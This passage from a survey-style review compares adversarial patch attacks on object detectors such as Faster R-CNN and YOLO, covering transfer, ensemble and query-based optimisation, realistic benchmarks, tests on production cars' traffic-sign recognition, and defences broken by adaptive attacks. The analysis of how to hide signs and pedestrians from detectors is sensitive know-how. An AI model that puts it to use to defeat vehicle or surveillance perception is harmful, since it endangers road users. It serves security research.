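Wu and colleagues made the most useful early comparison because they tested several patches on several detectors and included plain controls. They used two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. One proposes regions from features at a single resolution, and the other from a feature pyramid, which combines several resolutions. The table gives average precision for detecting people in COCO photographs, with a patch on each person.

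| Patch | Faster R-CNN, single | Faster R-CNN, pyramid | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN, single | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN, pyramid | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Made for YOLOv2 and pyramid | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

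The YOLOv2 patch lowered the score of each Faster R-CNN version slightly more than the patch made for that version. More than half of the drop on the pyramid version came from covering part of the person, since a plain grey patch lowered its score from 82.2 to 50.0. The optimised pattern lowered it by another 28.5 points. Patches made for Faster R-CNN transferred less well to YOLO. On YOLOv3, the patch made for the single-resolution version lowered the score by only 8 points more than the grey patch did.

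This asymmetry may come partly from how Wu and colleagues trained the patches. For Faster R-CNN, they shrank the training images to 250 pixels on the shorter side because this gave stronger attacks. For YOLO, they used 640 by 640 pixels. Resolution alone can limit transfer. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, patches trained on low-resolution images usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

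Wu and colleagues retrained the pyramid version from scratch, which gave it different weights but the same design. The patch made for the original lowered the original's score to 23.5 and the retrained copy's to 19.6, so the different weights offered no protection. Different weights alone are therefore less likely to explain why Wang and colleagues' printed stickers failed against their copy of Faster R-CNN.

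Transfer also depended on what the patch was printed on. The YOLOv2 poster was most effective against FCOS, an anchor-free detector, although Wu and colleagues had never trained a patch on a detector of that kind. When they printed the patterns on clothes, FCOS resisted them well.

In April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* compared patches for eight detectors, seven of them YOLO models. On the pedestrian dataset INRIA, patches made for YOLO models lowered Faster R-CNN to 32 to 44 mAP, and its own patch lowered it to 28.40. On COCO, the YOLO patches lowered it to 14 to 24 and its own patch to 8.31. These figures follow the paper's text on which axis of the main table shows the attacked detector. The table's heading reverses the axes, which is less plausible because a YOLOv2 patch would then work better on every other YOLO model on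 INRIA than on YOLOv2 itself. The researchers scored each detector against its own output on clean images, so every detector starts at 100 by definition and the scores are not comparable with Wu and colleagues'.

In these tests, Faster R-CNN patches worked well on several YOLO models. One reduced YOLOv3's score on INRIA to 11.49, slightly lower than the 11.98 with a patch made for YOLOv3. So the weak transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO that Wu and colleagues found does not always occur.

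*AdvSerial*, by contrast, reports success rates of only 3.81% to 29.90% when patches made for YOLO models were tested on Faster R-CNN. It also reports 79% for its own YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN and doesn't explain the conflict. Patches made for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded on YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while patches made for YOLO models succeeded on Deformable DETR in 16% to 62%.

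Patches made for classifiers transfer worst. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO only from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding natural image noise lowered it to 20.89, but without a score for noise alone, it is unclear how much the patches contributed.

### Training on several detectors at once

The obvious way to improve transfer is to optimise one patch against several detectors, called an ensemble, in the hope that it will exploit weaknesses they share. Wu and colleagues computed their objectness loss on each detector $j$ separately and added up the results:

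$$L_{\text{total}}(P) = \sum_j L_{\text{obj},\,j}(P).$$

The patch in the last row of the table was made for an ensemble of YOLOv2 and the pyramid version. With this patch, the single-resolution Faster R-CNN, which was not in the ensemble, scored 20.0, about one point lower than with either single-detector patch. YOLOv3, also outside the ensemble, scored 39.0, far higher than the 18.1 it scored with the YOLOv2 patch.

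Adding a second detector therefore made the patch much worse on YOLOv3. The ensemble patch's scores are close to the pyramid patch's in every column, so Faster R-CNN probably dominated the training. This can happen when the detectors' losses are simply summed, because a detector with more high-scoring boxes contributes more to the total loss and its gradient.

Balancing the detectors is meant to prevent this. In RPAttack, which hid every object in VOC from two detectors at once, Huang and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each detector and kept only its sign:

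$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \sum_i w_i\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_i).$$

Here $x_k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_i$ is the attack objective for detector $i$. Both detectors then have the same maximum effect on each pixel, however large their gradients are. The weight $w_i$ is meant to give more influence to a detector that still finds many objects, but the printed formula defines it as the number of objects found after the attack minus the number found before, with a minimum of 1. That difference is normally negative, so the weight would stay at 1.

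The measured gain from balancing was small, at most 0.4 percentage points more hidden objects on Faster R-CNN and 1.0 on YOLOv4. Huang and colleagues optimised against both detectors and tested on the same two, so their experiment doesn't measure transfer.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* adjusts the weights during training. If the total loss is $\sum_m \alpha_m L_m$, its gradient with respect to the weight $\alpha_m$ is just $L_m$, and the update is

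$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta L_m,$$

after which the weights are rescaled. Suppose two detectors start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2. With $\eta = 0.1$ the weights become 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. The detector that the patch fools least loses influence. This prevents one stubborn detector from dominating, but it also lets the optimiser neglect the detector where progress matters most.

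The adaptive weights lowered mAP by 0.4 points on Faster R-CNN and 0.3 on YOLOv5, the two detectors in the training ensemble, and by 0.1 on SSD, the only detector outside it. Differences this small could come from random variation between runs.

The same study provides a better test of ensembles because the researchers also left Faster R-CNN out of training in one run. A patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left Faster R-CNN at 33.87 mAP on COCO. Thys and colleagues' method, trained on YOLOv5 alone, left it at 33.57, and a white square left it at 45.61. Training on a second detector therefore didn't help against Faster R-CNN. The ensemble approach did better against SSD, where the patch trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN left SSD at 32.08, compared with 37.47 for Thys and colleagues' method trained on YOLOv5 alone. The two methods also differ in their losses and augmentations, so the ensemble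 may not account for all of that five-point difference.

### Getting more out of one detector

Training on several detectors takes more computation, and an attacker may not have several suitable ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to get better transfer from a single detector by borrowing methods that stop neural networks from fitting their training data too closely. They slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured the training images, and blanked out a random square of the patch so that its effect wouldn't depend on one spot. They also varied the detector, so that each training step used a slightly different network. In a block of layers that adds a correction $F(z)$ to its input $z$, they multiplied the correction by a random factor close to 1.

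Faster R-CNN scored 16.38 mAP against a patch trained this way on YOLOv2, compared with 39.27 against one trained with Thys and colleagues' method. When the patches were trained on YOLOv3 instead, the scores were 37.62 and 51.46. The choice of source detector therefore affected the score about as much as the improved training did.

Two later studies didn't reproduce T-SEA's advantage. In the 2026 driving study, T-SEA left Faster R-CNN at 34.41 on COCO, and Thys and colleagues' method left it at 33.57, which is slightly better for the attacker. In *AdvSerial*, T-SEA hid pedestrians from Faster R-CNN in 23% of cases, and the older method did so in 26%. Both studies used different scenes from T-SEA's original test, and the driving study counted all object classes, so T-SEA's gain may depend on conditions close to that test.

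### Optimising a patch from scores alone

An attacker who can send images to the target detector and read its scores does not need a patch that transfers from another detector. The attacker can use these queries to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute directly.

Let $r(\theta)$ be the drop in an object's score that patch $\theta$ causes. The attacker makes $M$ copies of the patch and adds a small random change $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to each. For a small $\sigma$, the score drop for copy $i$ is approximately

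$$r_i \approx r(\theta) + \sigma\,\varepsilon_i\cdot\nabla r.$$

The random changes have an average of zero and are independent for each pixel, so with enough copies

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\varepsilon_i \approx \sigma\nabla r.$$

Suppose that brightening one pixel by one unit lowers the object's score by 0.10, and darkening it by one unit lowers the score by 0.02. The average is $(0.10-0.02)/2 = 0.04$, which is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel. A colour patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 values, so an estimate from a few dozen queries is very rough, and the attack needs many rounds.

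*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* uses this method in an attack called PatchBandit, which also chooses where to put the patch. The attack divides the photograph into a grid and estimates how promising each location is from features such as texture and distance to an object. It chooses partly at random so that it also tries locations it has little information about. The table compares three detectors and includes the paper's two conflicting sets of query counts.

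| Detector | Photographs with successful attack | Median patch area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 or 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 or 8 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

Faster R-CNN was the easiest to attack and needed the smallest patches. The transformer-based YOLOS was the hardest, but the attack still succeeded on most photographs. These results cover only the most confident class in each photograph.

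The paper's own comparison gives little support for its conclusion that placement plays a key role. When the researchers replaced the location model with a simpler method that ignores the features, the success rate was 78.9% on YOLOv5 and 89.6% on Faster R-CNN, almost the same as before. Enlarging the patch sooner when progress stalled had a clearer benefit on YOLOv5, halving the median number of queries to 529 without reducing success.

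Queries are easy to make if the attacker has a copy of the detector, but over a network they take time and may cost money. Huang, Chen and colleagues also warn that frequent queries can reveal the attack. PatchBandit has to start again for each photograph. The paper compares its 49 queries with about 110,000 for an older universal patch against another YOLO model, and calls this a more than thousandfold saving. At the other figure of 1,079 queries per photograph, attacking about 100 photographs would take about as many queries as making that one universal patch.

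An attacker usually could not read a surveillance camera's scores. The researchers printed one patch, which they had optimised on a computer, and put it on bottles in front of YOLOv5. The detector called the original bottle a chair in one photograph and a television in another. It still reported two other bottles as "bottle", with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the boxes in the wrong place.

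## How well do patches hold up in large, realistic tests?

Physical tests of patches are usually small because they take so much work. Chen and colleagues' drive-by tests of their stop signs consisted of three drives, and Hu and colleagues filmed their optimised clothes from 2 metres away, where the pattern was large and sharp. Such tests are good evidence that an attack can work, but weak evidence of how often it would work on other streets, in other light and at other distances. Digital tests can cover thousands of photographs, but the software usually pastes the patch at full brightness and facing the camera, even when the sign is in shadow and at an angle. Studies also count success differently, so a higher success rate may reflect the scoring rather than a better patch.

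### One approach, five success rates

Suppose a car drives towards a stop sign with a patch on it. The detector processes one frame every 5 metres and reports one "stop sign" box in each frame. The scores and overlaps below are invented.

| Distance | Score without patch | Score with patch | IoU with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 35 m | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 30 m | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
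| 25 m | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 20 m | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 15 m | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 10 m | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 5 m | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

These outputs give five different success rates under five plausible rules:

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A frame with no overlapping box that scores at least 0.3 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| The same, leaving out frames where the detector misses even the ordinary sign | 2 of 7 (29%) |
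| A frame with no box that scores at least 0.3 and has an IoU of at least 0.5 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| A frame with no overlapping box that scores at least 0.8 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| A whole approach without any overlapping box that scores at least 0.3 | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The best rule for judging whether a patch has hidden an object depends on what the detector is for. A box that covers only part of a sign or a pedestrian can still make a car brake, so the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 can exaggerate the danger. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* therefore proposes a stricter measure, which counts a person as hidden only if no reported box overlaps them at all. This may be too strict in a crowd, where a neighbour's box can overlap the hidden person and make the attack count as a failure.

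The same measure is also lenient because it counts an image as a success if even one person in it goes undetected. If a patch has a 20% chance of hiding each person independently, it succeeds on $1-0.8^5 = 67\%$ of images of five people. Most studies haven't adopted this measure. In April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* still scored its digital attacks by mAP.

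### Patches rendered onto real traffic signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that puts simulated patches into real street photographs. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. For each sign, software found reference points on the outline and calculated how to tilt and stretch a flat patch to fit the sign's surface. The researchers checked every result by eye and corrected the errors.

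They estimated the lighting from the sign's own pixels. If $q_{20}$ and $q_{80}$ are the values below which 20% and 80% of those pixels lie, a patch pixel $P$ becomes

$$P' = (q_{80}-q_{20})\,P + q_{20}.$$

On a shaded sign with $q_{20}=0.1$ and $q_{80}=0.4$, white patch pixels drop from 1 to 0.4 and black ones rise from 0 to 0.1, so the patch keeps only 30% of its contrast. To test the method, the team took 44 pairs of photos of real signs, with and without printed patches, and compared the rendered patches with the printed ones. The typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rendering is a fair approximation.

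The benchmark's three detectors are Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO. The attacker has the detector's weights and makes one patch for each class of sign from five photographs. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, the medium one 10 by 20, and the large one consists of two medium ones. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, these sizes cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. The attack succeeds if the detector recognises the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch.

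The main version of the benchmark has 100 classes of sign. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled, with mAP in brackets.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% (72.9) | 18.5% (54.8) | 14.1% (68.2) |
| Small | 15.4% (59.4) | 33.7% (43.5) | 32.0% (60.4) |
| Medium | 22.4% (46.5) | 42.7% (36.6) | 35.4% (52.6) |
| Large | 50.0% (18.2) | 72.8% (19.4) | 62.8% (39.5) |

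Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. This is true of the small and medium patches in this table, but the large patch fooled YOLOF and DINO on most signs. They argue that such a large patch is conspicuous, and that earlier stop-sign attacks had high success rates because they used patches of about this size. Both points are fair, although being conspicuous matters less when no person is looking at the sign.

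The detectors also rank differently on the two measures. With the large patch, Faster R-CNN missed the fewest signs but had the lowest mAP. The share of missed signs depends on one confidence threshold, which was chosen to balance precision and recall on signs without patches. It also doesn't count false detections, which lower mAP.

A second version of the benchmark groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. Hingun and colleagues used it to compare tests on real signs with the simpler test common in earlier work, where software pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a background photograph. The table gives attack success rates.

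| Patch | Faster R-CNN, drawn | Faster R-CNN, real | YOLOF, drawn | YOLOF, real | DINO, drawn | DINO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Large | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Every attack appeared more effective on drawn signs than on real ones. For octagonal signs, the small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 97.5% of the drawn signs and 27.7% of the real ones. But attacks on real signs still succeeded more often than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs, but that figure fits only the small patch on DINO and may be left over from an earlier version of the paper.

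Success rates varied widely between classes. According to the appendix of *REAP*, the small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 89% of small diamond-shaped signs but only 6% of large ones. One reason is that the same patch covers more of a small sign. Another may be that the classes differ by size as well as shape, so the attack counts as a success if the detector labels a small diamond as a large one. The 39.2% average gives every class equal weight, although more than half of the signs are circles, where the success rate was 26%. Weighted by the number of signs in each class, the average is about 32%.

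Lighting changed the result more than any other rendering step. With the small patch and full rendering, Faster R-CNN scored 53.2 mAP. The score was 49.9 when the software only moved and resized the patch, without tilting it to match the sign, and 39.3 when it tilted the patch correctly but left out the lighting. Leaving out the lighting made the attack look stronger by about 14 points of mAP, four times as much as ignoring the tilt did. Digital tests that paste patches at full brightness probably also overstate the patches' effect.

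The benchmark may also underestimate a determined attacker, who could use more than five photographs. Adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation made little difference, raising Faster R-CNN's misses from 15.4% to 16.1% at most. The main tables don't include a plain patch, so it is unclear how much of the large patch's effect comes from simply covering the sign.

### Printed patches in public places

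The patches in these results were never printed. For *APRICOT*, 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of printed patches in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three of the 60 patches, which were about 10 inches across, and photographed them in at least five public places. In these creation attacks, a detection counted if it scored above 0.30 and had an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. A low IoU limit helps the attacker in a creation attack but helps the detector in a disappearance attack.

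All three detectors reported the attacker's chosen object less often in these photographs of printed patches than in digital tests. With patches made for the detector under test, the rate fell from 50% to 17% for Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% for SSD and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN was the easiest to fool, and even the printed patches made for SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD (6%).

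The size of the patch in the picture explains much of the drop, so the printer and the camera don't account for all of it. The table covers Faster R-CNN with patches made for it.

| Test | Images | Chosen object reported | Any object reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, patch under 10% of the image | 100 | 7% | 80% |
| Digital, 10% to 20% | 120 | 64% | 92% |
| Digital, over 20% | 80 | 83% | 98% |
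| Printed, under 10% | 333 | 15% | 41% |
| Printed, 10% to 20% | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Printed, over 20% | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the printed patches were small in the picture, compared with a third of the digital ones. Among small patches, the printed ones produced the chosen object more often than the digital ones. They produced an object of any kind less often, but they were also smaller, typically filling about 2% of the photograph, while the digital ones filled at least 5%.

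Viewing angle had little measurable effect up to 45 degrees. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in 21% of photographs taken nearly head-on and 16% of those taken at 5 to 45 degrees, a difference that could easily be chance. SSD's rate with its own patches was 6% in both groups, and RetinaNet's was 2% and 3%. Faster R-CNN never reported the chosen object at steeper angles, but there were only nine such photographs of its patches and 15 in the whole collection, too few to show whether patches work at those angles. The 20 volunteers photographed 60 patches, so each patch probably had just one photographer, whose habits may have affected its results.

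### One patch from many viewpoints

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how a patch performs when only the camera moves. They reconstructed real scenes from many photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs that software can render from new positions. They optimised a patch for one view, fixed it to the object's surface in the reconstruction and rendered the scene from other positions. This gave them a map of the distances and angles at which the patch works.

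To check the method, the researchers attached printed patches to seven real objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches succeeded against an image classifier in 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the matching renderings. With the usual method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture, they succeeded in 51.7%.

These averages look close because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Within a metre of the object and at more than 45 degrees from head-on, the real patches succeeded in 0.2% of photographs and the pasted ones in 59.9%. Across all eight combinations of distance and angle, the average error was 19 percentage points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction. Beyond 3 metres, though, the reconstruction was less accurate than pasting. At that distance and within 15 degrees of head-on, it gave a success rate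 of 42%, when the real rate was 25%. This is a serious weakness for tests involving road signs, which a car has to recognise from much farther away.

Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, 28 of them driving scenes with traffic signs. They tested YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, so the results don't carry over directly to Faster R-CNN. They subtracted the detectors' miss rate without a patch so that the patch wasn't credited with signs that were hard to detect anyway. The disappearance attacks worked best near the view used for optimisation and weakened as the camera moved away from it. In the driving scenes, the decline was uneven because a car passes to one side of a roadside sign, which makes the viewing angle increasingly oblique.

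In a separate test on classifiers, Yuan and Zhang found that patches optimised without EOT had almost no effect from new viewpoints. Simulated changes of position, size and perspective helped a lot, while simulated blur and camera noise did almost nothing on their own. These results are compatible with REAP's finding that lighting matters more than tilt, because the two studies tested different things. Hingun and colleagues asked how accurately software has to draw a patch on signs in existing photographs, whereas Yuan and Zhang moved the camera and didn't vary the lighting.

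Simulation gives even more control over test conditions. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) placed 23 published attack patterns in the driving simulator CARLA and ran 48 detectors, including Faster R-CNN. Each pattern appeared under the same weather, sun, distances and camera angles, as did clean and random-noise versions for comparison. Success was measured as the relative loss of recall, so false detections did not count. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the success rate is $1-0.72/0.90 = 20\%$.

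Most patterns meant to hide people stayed below 20%. Hu and colleagues' repeating texture was the most effective of these, which makes sense because it was designed to hide a wearer seen from any side. Patterns for vehicles did better, with some above 70%, probably because their makers had optimised them on three-dimensional models. The most resistant detectors included the YOLO models and several other recent designs, but Lian and colleagues do not list Faster R-CNN among them.

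These low rates don't show that an attacker with the detector's weights would fail. Lian and colleagues used existing patterns rather than optimising new ones for each of the 48 detectors, so most of their results measure transfer. A few of the patterns were designed for other tasks, such as misleading software that estimates distance.

### Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

The most realistic target is a car that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. The researchers don't say which car gave which result.

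The researchers rebuilt three published disappearance attacks, including those of Eykholt and colleagues and *Seeing isn't Believing*. They optimised each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, then drove the cars past the printed signs on the roof of a car park. Across five combinations of car and sign, this made 30 tests of three runs each. The car displayed the correct sign in every run of 28 tests, and the attack worked in every run of the other two. Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one was Eykholt and colleagues' attack optimised on Faster R-CNN.

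The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Three runs are too few to show that an attack never works in a given test, since one that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in 6% of cases. But 84 failures in 90 runs are strong evidence that these attacks do not generally transfer to commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. The two studies are compatible, because success on one car is only weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

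Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is how the cars store signs in memory. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

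With such a memory, hiding a sign requires the attack to work all the way to the sign, while a false sign needs to fool the detector only once. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. If the stretches are independent, the success rates for a whole approach are

$$\text{hiding: } \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{creation: } 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

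A hiding attack must work in every stretch of an approach, while a creation attack needs to work in only one. If there are five stretches and each attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each, hiding works in 3% of approaches and creation in 97%. A conventional average gives 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to printed stop signs and research detectors whose weights were available to the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues' attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. Success rates of about 100% beyond 20 metres raise the average, but they barely affect the whole-approach estimate because it multiplies the rates together. For *Seeing isn't Believing*, the hiding attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while the same team's creation attack reached 87.6%.

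Treating the stretches as independent probably overstates how hard it is to hide a sign, because a detector that misses the sign in one stretch is likely to miss it in the next. Even with perfect correlation, the overall success rate couldn't exceed the rate in the weakest stretch. For Eykholt and colleagues' attack, the weakest stretch was between 5 and 10 metres, where the success rate was 10%. Late detection is also dangerous. In the invented example, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 first finds the sign at 10 metres. The car would then keep the sign in memory, but at 30 miles per hour it needs about 15 metres to stop.

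The slow speed of the car-park tests also favoured the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. If a car takes one second to store a sign, an attack that works in 80% of one-second stretches would hide the sign in about half of the fast approaches ($0.8^3$) but in fewer than 1% of the slow ones ($0.8^{22}$).

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled had that memory.

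## How effective are patches against a defended Faster R-CNN?

The tests so far used versions of Faster R-CNN with no defence against patches. Adding a defence usually makes patches optimised on an undefended detector much less effective, but attackers who know the defence can often recover most of the lost effect.

### Attacks designed around the defence

One simple defence is to compress every image as a JPEG before Faster R-CNN processes it, which is meant to blur the fine structure of any patch. Liu, Levine and colleagues tested this on COCO with patches 75 pixels wide. Without compression, the patches lowered mAP from 49.0 to 19.8. With compression, mAP under attack was 39.7, so the defence seemed to undo about two thirds of the damage. When they optimised the patches to account for the compression, mAP fell to 22.8.

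The second test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises with knowledge of the defence. It is the fairer test because a defence that depends on secrecy will fail once someone reads the paper or obtains the product. The ordinary attack still measures how well the defence works against attackers who lack that knowledge.

Adaptive attacks are hard to do well because many defences block gradients. For example, a defence that masks every pixel with a patch probability above 0.5 gives the optimiser no useful gradient, for the same reason as NMS. Attackers can use a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when running the defence but ignores it when computing the gradient. The optimiser can then gradually lower the probability below 0.5. A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that no effective patch exists, because the attacker may not have searched well enough.

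### Finding the patch and masking it

Liu, Levine and colleagues' own defence, Segment and Complete (SAC), tries to remove the patch before the detector runs, so Faster R-CNN needs no retraining. It works as follows:

1. A segmenter, a small network that judges each pixel separately, marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch.
2. A shape-completion step extends the marked area to cover a whole square.
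3. The software blacks out that area and passes the image to Faster R-CNN.

The researchers trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with patches made to fool Faster R-CNN. They then trained it further on patches optimised to fool the segmenter itself, a step they call self adversarial training.

Shape completion compares the marked pixels with every possible square of several sizes. Let $\hat M$ be the segmenter's mask and $M_s$ a square of side $s$. The defence blacks out the whole square if

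$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, M_s)}{s^2} \le \gamma,$$

where $d_H$ counts the pixels on which the two masks differ and $\gamma$ is the tolerated error. Suppose the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the segmenter misses 2,500 of its pixels and wrongly marks 500 outside it. The difference is 3,000 pixels, or 30% of the patch area. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the true square qualifies, and so does every copy shifted sideways by up to five pixels, since each pixel of shift adds at most 200 differences. The mask therefore covers the entire patch and a small margin around it. This guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error stays within the limit, and an attacker can try to push it beyond that.

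The table gives Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO.

| Patch width | No defence | SAC, ordinary attack | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 75 pixels | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 100 pixels | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| 125 pixels | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |

SAC did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and the adaptive attack lowered mAP by only one or two points more than the ordinary one. Most of this robustness came from self adversarial training. Under the adaptive attack with 100-pixel patches, mAP was 18.7 with the basic segmenter, 40.5 after self adversarial training and 44.0 when shape completion was added.

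SAC also worked on the printed patches of *APRICOT* after the researchers retrained the segmenter on other photographs from the collection. The defense reduced the number of photographs in which Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's chosen object from 11 of 138 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%).

### What later attacks did to such defences

Other groups have since found SAC much weaker. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, an adaptive version of Thys and colleagues' patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP for people from about 96 on clean images to 36.99 without a defence and 57.72 with SAC. SAC recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 86% in its makers' test with 100-pixel patches. Hu and colleagues' repeating clothing texture lowered AP to 0.21 without SAC and 0.25 with it.

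Patch placement may explain part of the difference. Liu, Levine and colleagues put patches at random positions, where blacking them out often hides nothing important. A patch on a person's body covers part of the person, and blacking it out doesn't bring that part back. A texture that covers all the clothing leaves even less of the person visible.

The segmenter also depends on having seen similar patches in training. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, SAC hardly ever found the patch in a natural-looking attack, so person AP was 73.47 with the defence and 73.48 without it. With Wu and colleagues' "invisibility cloak" patches, AP was 4.17 with the original segmenter and 71.29 after it was trained on a larger and more varied collection that did not include those patches.

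Several other defences in the benchmark did better than SAC on Faster R-CNN under ordinary attack. Person AP averaged 46.37 without a defence, 65.78 with SAC and 85.81 with NAPGuard, which trains a second detector to find patches. Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences adaptively and concluded that such attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was among the easiest to bypass. A defence that smooths areas of strong pixel variation was also easy to bypass, because the attacker could make a smoother patch.

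The PAD defence remained fairly robust, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its large segmentation model making gradients hard to optimise. That is weak grounds for confidence, since a search that needs no gradients might still succeed. Their argument for Jedi is better. Jedi looks for areas with unusually high information content, and a patch without this property can evade it but also does less damage to the object detector.

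*SpaNN* (2025) introduces a patch detector of the same name and describes an adaptive attack on it. Although the patches from this attack were not optimised against Jedi, they reduced Jedi's detection rate well below what its developers had reported under adaptive attack.

Enlarging the patch can also defeat a defence. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a defence called FNC on Faster R-CNN. At the usual patch size, person AP was above 53 with FNC under every attack tried, compared with 37.30 without it. With a patch 1.5 times as wide, which has more than double the area, FNC no longer gave a significant benefit against the strongest adaptive patch.

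### Training the detector on patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. During training, software keeps generating new attacks on the current version of the detector, which learns to give the correct output despite them. *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021) used this method against creation attacks.

Optimising a new patch from scratch at every training step would take too long. Gittings and colleagues instead trained a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers and a target class into a patch. Each round of training had three steps:

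1. The generator produced patches for some of the 80 COCO classes, and software pasted them into training photographs at random positions, covering 5% to 25% of the image.
2. The detector learned to find the real objects in both the clean and the patched photographs, and to report nothing at the patch.
3. The generator learned to make patches that the updated detector would again mistake for objects.

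They then attacked the finished detector with patches optimised separately, without the generator. The table gives mAP on COCO for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. "Old weights" means the attacker optimised the patch on the undefended detector, and "new weights" means the attacker optimised it on the defended one.

| Patch | Undefended | Defended, old weights | Defended, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
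| None | 41.79 | 41.38 | 41.38 |
| Random noise | 35.11 | 36.39 | 36.39 |
| Pixels optimised directly | 3.86 | 33.06 | 5.63 |
| Optimised to have more natural textures | 4.75 | 9.71 | 5.11 |

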